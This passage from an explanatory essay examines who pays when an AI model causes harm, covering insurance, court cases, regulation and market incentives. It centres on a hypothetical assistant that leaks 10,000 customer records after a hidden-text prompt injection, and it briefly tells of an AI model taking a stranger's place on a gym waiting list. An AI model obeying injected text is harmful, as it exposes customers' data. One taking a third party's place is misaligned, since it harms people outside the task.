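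The exclusion's definition of generative AI covers any trained system that can create content or responses, and courts often read "arising out of" broadly. If the assistant drafts a letter wrongly accusing a customer of fraud, and a handler changes two words and sends it to the customer's employer, the libel claim might fall under the exclusion even though a person approved the letter.

The exclusions make less difference for the 10,000 leaked records, because general liability policies have commonly excluded data breaches for about a decade, which is why companies buy separate cyber policies. The insurer should read its cyber policy first. It can describe the white-text attack to its broker and ask for written confirmation that the policy would pay, including when an employee or the assistant sent the data out with valid access.

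### Why AI is awkward to insure

Insurance works best when losses are independent. If 1,000 companies each have a 2% chance of a leak in a year, their insurer expects 20 claims and will rarely get more than 30. If they all use the same assistant and one flaw exposes them together, the insurer still averages 20 claims a year, but now has a 2% chance of 1,000 claims and a 98% chance of none. An insurer that collected premiums for 20 claims could not survive a year with 1,000. Real portfolios fall between these two cases, since many companies share a few models but configure them differently.

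Some companies sell insurance against AI failures. The reinsurer Munich Re has offered aiSure policies since 2018, mainly to vendors that guarantee their product's performance and want someone else to pay if it misses the agreed figure. In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. The *Financial Times* reported that these pay when an AI system performs worse than the insurers initially expected, rather than for a single mistake. Its example was a chatbot whose share of correct answers falls from 95% to 85%. Vendors of AI agents can also get insurance through the company behind the AIUC-1 certificate.

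A test before the policy starts helps buyers, because the company that sets the price loses money if the test is too easy. But the event that triggers payment has to match the loss. If the insurer's assistant leaked 10,000 records while its letters stayed as accurate as ever, a policy that pays for a fall in accuracy would pay nothing. A policy may also cover only the model and settings that the testers examined, so later changes may not be covered.

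Published examples of paid claims under these policies are hard to find, which may only be because most of the policies are new or because companies prefer to settle quietly. Until some appear, a buyer can't judge how an insurer will interpret words such as "failure" or "performance", and the price of a policy is weak evidence of how risky the assistant is.

### Courts and lawmakers

*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, from February 2024, is the usual starting point for the buyer's liability to its own customers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including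 interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault, since customers can't be expected to check one part of a company's website against another. The insurer should assume that it will be held liable for a false promise of payment in the same way.

In later cases, people have sued the companies that supply AI systems, not just those that deploy them. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued the company whose software screened his applications instead of the employers that had rejected him. A federal court in California allowed the case to proceed in July 2024 on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 it let other applicants over 40 join. That same month, a federal court in Florida allowed a mother whose son had died by suicide to pursue product liability claims against Character Technologies, which makes a chatbot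 app. These rulings were preliminary and neither case concerned a leak, but they suggest that a vendor can't rely on its contracts to prevent lawsuits by third parties.

In Europe, a revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, put on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for injury, damaged property and destroyed data without proving that the maker was careless. The directive would not help the insurer's customers much, because it doesn't count a leak as destruction of data and leaves leaks to data protection law.

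US regulators are using older consumer protection powers to investigate AI companies. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, reportedly asking for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and sent demands to people at other AI companies. These investigations do not establish that any company broke the law. Because the commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, the inquiry could make false promises about safeguards more expensive for AI companies, even if buyers never receive any of the money those companies pay.

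The SAFE AI Act would shift losses more directly. The discussion draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The insurer's customers are third parties, so they might be able to sue the laboratory over the 10,000 records. The laboratory could reply that the model did what an attacker intended, and that the vendor gave the assistant too much access. It could also claim the damages from the vendor under the indemnity for customers' data. Unless the final law limits such clauses, a company much smaller than the developer might end up paying.

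### Does customer pressure make AI safer?

Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, argued at a *WIRED* event in December 2025 that the market will reward companies that build reliable AI, because customers want reliability as well as capability. She compared publishing a model's failures to a carmaker publishing its crash tests. Anthropic sells itself on safety and gains if people believe this, but the argument works well for prompt injection. A hijacked assistant costs the buyer money, buyers ask about the risk, and providers publish results that buyers can compare. Newer models are harder to hijack, probably in part because of customer pressure, though a laboratory worried about its reputation would have worked on the problem anyway.

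In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield expect market forces to produce too little safety when customers can't judge a product's risks or when the harm falls on other people. Competition can make this worse, because a company that slows down to be careful may lose customers to one that doesn't. Better information, such as a certificate with strict requirements, helps customers judge risks, but even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for a stranger's safety.

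Buyers may even prefer weaker safeguards. Suppose a laboratory adds a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, and it wrongly stops 1% of the insurer's 20,000 emails a month, perhaps those that mention infections or laboratory accidents. At six minutes each, the 200 blocked emails take up 20 hours of the handlers' time. The insurer gains almost nothing from the classifier, because none of its staff were going to build a weapon. If a rival laboratory offers an equally good model with a looser classifier, the insurer will prefer it, as will thousands of other companies with equally harmless work. Anthropic took this commercial risk when it brought back Fable 5 with a classifier that flagged innocent coding requests more often.

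Buyers have some interest in preventing a disaster, because governments might respond by withdrawing the models they depend on. But one insurer's choice of model hardly affects the chance of a disaster, so each buyer can leave it to the others to be cautious.

Liability could give companies that sell AI a financial reason to prevent harm to third parties, and could give their customers one too, through higher prices. Gabriel Weil (2024) makes this argument in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, but points out that some harms would be too large for any company or its insurance to cover, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become catastrophes, so that developers pay for the risk before a catastrophe happens.

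Markets can also fail to discourage small harms to strangers. An AI assistant took an Australian's place on a gym's waiting list, and its user got into the class. The Australian had no contract with the company behind the assistant, and the loss was too small to be worth a lawsuit.
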